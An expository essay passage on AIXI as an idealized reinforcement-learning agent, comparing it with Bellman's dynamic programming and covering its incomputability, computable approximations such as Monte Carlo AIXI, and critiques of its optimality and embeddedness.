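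The perfect procedure also sets a standard for shortcuts. Suppose a program has found a move that guarantees a draw and is examining another. As soon as it finds one reply that beats the second move, it can ignore all the other replies. Alpha-beta pruning, as this is called, gives the same answer as the full search to the same depth, and in the best case it cuts the 729 million lines to about 54,000. Proving that the shortcut is safe requires first defining the full search's result.

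In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) makes a similar case for AIXI. He says unlimited computing power would make perfect chess trivial but not driving a car, because nobody has defined the driving problem mathematically. He offers AIXI as a definition of the whole problem of artificial intelligence. But the definition takes the reward as given, so it would not help a firm that can't say what it wants to maximize. Rust mainly blames this difficulty for the scarcity of successful dynamic programs.

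A sceptic can object that Shannon's paper also describes a feasible chess procedure, which looks a few moves ahead and then scores the position, for example by counting the pieces. Shannon is therefore a poor example of a theorist who ignored computing and left the practical work to others.

The defender can reply that an unbounded solution is useful when it is the limit of bounded ones. As Shannon's feasible program searches deeper, it comes closer to perfect play, and if it could search to the end of the game it would no longer need to count pieces. That seems right to me as a defence of Shannon, and dynamic programming passes the same test, since the values for a long but finite process approach those for an endless one. AIXI passes only if computers can run methods that perform tolerably well now and come closer to AIXI as computers improve.

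### From Bellman's equation to AIXI's formula

Hutter begins with an agent that knows the probabilities. In each cycle the agent takes an action *a* and receives a response *x*, which consists of an observation and a reward *r*. Its state is the complete history *h* of past actions and responses. If *μ*(*x* | *h*, *a*) is the probability of response *x*, then the value of a history is

*V*(*h*) = max over *a* of Σ *μ*(*x* | *h*, *a*) [ *r* + *V*(*hax*) ],

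where the sum runs over the possible responses and *hax* is the history with the new action and response added. The value is zero once the agent's last cycle is over. This is an ordinary Bellman equation with an unusually large state.

In an unknown environment the agent doesn't have *μ*. Hutter replaces it with a mixture of all the environments that a computer program could generate, in which a program of *l* bits has weight 2⁻ˡ. Each extra bit halves the weight, so simple environments count for more. Making this replacement and writing out all the stages gives AIXI's action at time *t*, when it looks *m* steps ahead:

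arg max(*a*ₜ) Σ(*x*ₜ) … max(*a*ₜ₊ₘ) Σ(*x*ₜ₊ₘ) [ *r*ₜ + … + *r*ₜ₊ₘ ] Σ(*q*) 2⁻ˡ

The letter in brackets after each max or Σ is the quantity that varies. The formula is easiest to read from the right:

- The last sum covers every program *q* that, given the agent's actions, would produce exactly the responses received so far, followed by the future responses under consideration. It adds up their weights, and *l* is the length of each program.
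- The square brackets contain the total reward in that future.
- The alternating maxima and sums have the same job as in Bellman's equation. At each later step the agent will choose the best action after seeing what has happened by then, and it averages over what might happen next.
- "Arg max" means the action that gives the largest result, instead of the result itself.

Suppose that only two programs fit everything the agent has seen, one of 10 bits and one of 12. (In reality infinitely many would fit.) The shorter one has four times the weight, so the agent gives it 80 percent probability. Under both programs, an old button pays 4 every time. A new button always pays nothing under the shorter program and always pays 10 under the longer one. With one press left, the agent should stay with the old button, because the new one is worth only 2 on average. With three presses left, it should try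 the new one and return to the old one if the new one pays nothing. It will then average 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 8 = 12.4, against 12 from pressing only the old button.

AIXI faces the slot-machine player's problem with a different prior, a comparison Hutter himself makes. A player who starts with a uniform prior and maximizes her expected winnings has the best policy by construction, and one can call AIXI optimal in the same sense.

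The mixture also learns. Veness and colleagues restate a theorem that if the shortest description of the true environment takes *K* bits, the expected squared errors in AIXI's predictions add up to at most *K* ln 2, however long the agent lives. For an environment of 100 bits, the total is at most about 69. But the theorem covers only predictions about the actions the agent actually takes, so an agent that never presses the new button makes no errors about it and learns nothing about it.

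AIXI keeps Bellman's equation but loses most of its practical advantage. Dynamic programming saves work because many sequences of decisions lead to the same state, so one calculation serves them all. The slot-machine player, for example, only had to count each machine's wins and losses. AIXI can't summarize its past like this, because some program in the mixture may make the next response depend on any detail of it, so two different pasts never lead to the same state. Hutter observes that each state occurs at most once in the agent's life, and he finds the written-out formula more natural than what he calls a "pseudo-recursive" Bellman equation.

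### How far out of reach

Exact methods can solve a Markov decision process with finitely many states in time polynomial in the number of states. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, place the problem among the hardest that can be solved in polynomial time. The curse of dimensionality arises because the number of states itself grows exponentially with the number of variables that describe a state. A large enough computer could still, in principle, solve any such problem, and the planner would know when it had finished.

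No such computer exists for AIXI. The formula requires the total weight of all programs that fit the history, and no general method can find them all. A program that has printed nothing after a million steps may print something at the next step, or it may never print anything. One can run more programs for longer and keep adding the weights of those that match, but one never learns how much weight is still missing.

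Leike and Hutter use the arithmetical hierarchy, a standard ranking of incomputable problems by difficulty, to find out how incomputable AIXI is. The important distinction is whether a problem is limit computable, meaning that some program keeps revising its answer and eventually gets as close as one likes to the right one, although nobody can tell when. For example, to find out whether another program ever stops, one can run it and answer "no" until it stops, then "yes". The answer is eventually right in every case, but a person who has just heard "no" can't be sure of it.

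Leike and Hutter argue that an ideal agent has to be at least limit computable. Otherwise, they write, it would be "useless to guide practical research". Their results for AIXI depend on how one defines it:

| Version of AIXI | Exactly optimal | Within a small margin of optimal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Endless future, Hutter's original value | Not limit computable | Not limit computable |
| Endless future, recursive value | Open | Limit computable |
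| Fixed lifetime | Open | Limit computable |

Here "open" means that the bounds in their paper don't settle the question. The negative results hold for particular choices of the programming language used to measure program length.

Ties make exact optimality difficult. If two actions are equally good, the one with the higher estimate may keep changing forever as the calculation runs, so the choice never settles. If the agent only needs to be within a small margin of the best, either action will do.

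The other difficulty comes from programs that stop producing responses, which for the agent amounts to the end of the world. Hutter's original definition of value conditions on surviving forever, so a program that gives a reward for a hundred cycles and then stops contributes nothing. Applying the definition therefore requires knowing which programs will keep responding forever. The recursive definition, like Bellman's, counts each reward as it comes and adds the value of the history that follows, so those hundred rewards count. In this respect, Bellman's form suits an idealized agent better.

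None of these versions is computable. A calculation can only approach the near-optimal ones, and it does not indicate when its answer is still bad.

The contrast with dynamic programming is less sharp than this suggests. Planning in a Markov decision process is undecidable in general if the planner can't observe the state directly, according to work that Leike and Hutter cite, so no program can solve every case of this modest variation on Bellman's own subject. A single value table for all the products of the steel company that Rust studied is as unattainable in practice as the output of AIXI.

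The two theories differ in their small cases. Bellman and Dreyfus could solve a problem with two industries exactly and check the answer by hand. AIXI also has a small version, which allows only a short list of programs that are certain to respond, as in the example with the buttons, but this is one of Bellman and Kalaba's adaptive processes with an unusual prior. AIXI is new because it considers every computable environment, and no small case does that.

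### Versions that a computer can run

Hutter's remedy is a variant called AIXI*tl*, which considers only policies whose programs are at most *l* bits long and take at most *t* steps per cycle. Each program must also have a provable lower bound on the reward it can earn, and the agent follows the program with the highest bound. Hutter argues that AIXI*tl* is at least as intelligent, by his own measure, as any other agent within the same limits.

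AIXI*tl* is computable, and its running time per cycle is of the order of *t* × 2ˡ. If each program gets a thousand steps and the computer performs a billion steps a second, programs of up to 20 bits take about a second. Programs of up to 100 bits, the length of about 12 characters of text, would take about 4 × 10¹⁶ years. This is the same kind of obstacle as the curse of dimensionality, with program length in place of the number of variables. Like Shannon's feasible program, AIXI*tl* improves as the computer grows, but it would be hopeless at most tasks on any computer that one could build. Veness and colleagues say that such algorithms are not practical in general.

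AIXI's formula has a planning part, the alternating maxima and sums, and a learning part, the mixture of programs. "A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation" replaces each part with an adapted version of an existing algorithm.

The agent plans with Monte Carlo tree search, a method that had already worked well in Go programs. It simulates a few hundred or a few thousand possible futures rather than examining them all, and runs more simulations of the actions that have done well so far. With 3 actions and 4 possible responses, each step can go 12 ways, so ten steps can go about 62 billion ways.

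The agent learns by context tree weighting, a method from data compression. It predicts each new bit from the bits just before it. A tree specifies how many earlier bits to use in each situation, and smaller trees get more weight. There are 458,330 such trees for contexts of up to five bits, and some tests used contexts of up to 96 bits. Because the trees share branches, the agent can average over all of them exactly without listing them, much as a dynamic program avoids listing every sequence of decisions.

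Veness and colleagues tested the agent on nine problems without telling it the rules of any of them. It came close to the best possible performance on the eight small ones. These are some of the requirements:

| Problem | Cycles of experience | Search time per decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Finding cheese in a small maze | 2,500 | 0.5 seconds |
| Tiger | 25,000 | 10.6 seconds |
| Noughts and crosses against a random opponent | 500,000 | 4.1 seconds |
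| Poker with a pack of three cards | 5,000,000 | 0.1 seconds |

In the Tiger problem, one of two doors hides a tiger and the other hides gold. The agent can listen, which loses 1 point and correctly indicates the tiger's door 85 percent of the time. Finding the gold earns 10 points and meeting the tiger loses 100, and the game restarts after either. After listening once, opening the door that seems to hide the gold loses 6.5 points on average.

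For someone who knows the rules, this is nearly the problem of the ammunition inspector, with doors in place of shells. The best policy is to listen until one side leads by two, and it earns an average of about 1.08 per cycle. The agent, which had to discover all this for itself, averaged 1.12 in a test. (The excess is luck. Over the 5,000 cycles of such a test, the average can easily be off by 0.1.)

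The ninth problem was a version of the video game Pac-Man in which the player sees only its immediate surroundings. It has about 10⁶⁰ states, and nobody knows the best policy. The agent learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts, but it did not learn to chase them after eating a power pill, and it sometimes behaved erratically in long corridors.

Veness and colleagues conclude that AIXI can motivate practical algorithms, which had been in doubt. Their claim is fair, and it is the defender's best evidence. They used the formula to decide which two parts to combine and what each had to do, and the combination matched or beat two rival learning programs wherever they could be compared. But game programmers and specialists in data compression had developed the parts without AIXI.

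The agent also lacked one of AIXI's most attractive features, the ability to try something new exactly when the expected benefit of learning outweighs the reward given up. To do the same, the agent would have had to plan much further ahead than the available computation allowed, so Veness and colleagues made it act at random some of the time. In the Pac-Man test, it chose almost every action at random at first, and still chose more than a third at random after 100,000 cycles.

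The agent built by Veness and colleagues would not become AIXI on a faster computer. More simulations bring its planning closer to optimal, but only for environments that a tree of limited depth can predict. They thought it unrealistic to expect the agent to cope with real images or sound. Getting closer to AIXI would also require repeatedly enlarging the class of environments, and a larger class may not have a shortcut as good as context tree weighting.

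### Trouble with the ideal

In dynamic programming with known probabilities, people agree on what the optimal policy is, even if they fail to compute it. It is less certain that AIXI is the right ideal.

Hutter already knew that no agent can do well in every environment. In one world, pressing the left button on the first day brings rewards for life and pressing the right one brings nothing; in another, the rewards are reversed. An agent must choose before it can tell which world it is in. Hutter therefore settled for a weaker property, Pareto optimality, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in some.

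Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, showed that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments. Even an agent that only presses the left button is Pareto optimal, because some environment rewards that behaviour and punishes any departure from it. He concluded that this result, together with AIXI's dependence on its prior, undermines all existing claims that AIXI is optimal.

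Even in the two-button example, the agent's choice depends on the prior, because a program's length depends on the language it is written in. If another language could express each program in 10 bits, the agent would press the new button even with only one press left. If the second program needed 30 bits instead of 12, the agent would ignore the new button unless it had about 700,000 presses left. Leike proved that a bad choice of prior can make AIXI misbehave drastically.

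Other agents do have objective guarantees. Thompson sampling picks an environment at random in proportion to its current weight, acts for a while as if that environment were the true one, and then picks again. Leike proved that its performance approaches that of the best policy. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) also describes a limit-computable agent with a somewhat weaker guarantee of this kind. So a researcher who wants to start from an unbounded ideal now has to choose which one to use.

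Another problem is that AIXI treats itself as standing outside the world. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare it to someone playing a video game, who watches a screen and presses buttons but doesn't think the game is simulating him. A real machine is part of its environment, which can damage or alter it. But every environment in AIXI's mixture is simpler, in terms of computability, than AIXI itself, so AIXI can't treat its own behaviour as something that one of them produced.

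The obvious fix is to let the programs in the mixture predict the agent's actions as well as the responses to them. Wyeth and Hutter tested this idea on about the simplest environment there is, which gives a reward of 1 if the agent chooses 1 and 0 if it chooses 0. They proved that for some sequences of actions, the modified agent never becomes reliably certain of this rule, however long the rule has held. With an adjustment to the probabilities, the agent does learn every deterministic environment. They don't know whether the failure would matter in practice, because the agent might never choose one of those sequences.

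Wyeth and Hutter think more highly of another repair, reflective AIXI. It relies on a hypothetical device called a reflective oracle, which answers questions about programs that may themselves consult the device. This lets an agent reason about others as powerful as itself. One such oracle is limit computable, so a calculation that keeps improving its answer can approach the agent. No one has shown this for AIXI without allowing a margin of error. But reflective AIXI still assumes unbounded computation, which Wyeth and Hutter call a serious limitation.

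*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) uses the same kind of oracle for agents that predict their own actions and meet others like themselves. Suppose two identical agents can each cooperate or defect. Both score 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, while a lone defector scores 5 and the other scores 0. In standard game theory both defect, because each scores more by defecting whatever the other does. An agent that treats its own choice as evidence about its copy's choice will cooperate if it thinks the chance of a matching choice is above 5/7, and both agents then score 3.

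Most of the group work at Google, and they say that their idealized agents might become a "gold standard" for learning among several agents. They also point out that today's AI agents run on models that predict actions and observations together, which makes the theory a good model of such systems. If so, the theory is catching up with existing practice.

### What the practical origins change

The argument from precedent is that researchers should start with the ideal and leave computing for later. A success supports this advice only if someone achieved it by working that way, so Bellman's motives matter here, even though they don't affect whether his equation is true or how engineers use it in reinforcement learning today. Bellman had clients' problems from the start and had his first computed curves by 1953, so dynamic programming is weak support at best.

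The practical setting also exposed mistakes and gaps early. The Air Force's criticism changed the bombing problem, Karlin and Shapiro had a counterexample to the gold-mining rule about a year later, and the fixed ratio in the steel problem showed up in computed results. All of this depended on having clients, or problems small enough to solve.

Corrections to AIXI took longer. Hutter published the theory in 2000, and Leike's thesis appeared sixteen years later. Far fewer people worked on AIXI than worked on planning methods in the 1950s, which could explain much of the delay. The lack of a program to run does not fully explain it, since Leike found the problems by proving theorems, as any critic of an unbounded theory can.

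The defender's case is stronger for the decades after 1960. Realistic problems with many variables stayed out of reach, and for these the Bellman equation was an ideal that nobody could compute. At Norfolk Southern, for example, Powell and his colleagues used it to define what their simulation had to approximate, so an unattainable solution did guide a working system.

Even in the 1950s, people could test an approximation on a smaller problem whose exact answer they knew. Veness and colleagues did the same with the Tiger problem. They could say that their agent was close to optimal because anyone who knows the rules can calculate the best policy by dynamic programming. They could not calculate what AIXI itself would have done after the same 25,000 cycles, so the test measures how well the agent plays but not how closely it resembles AIXI.
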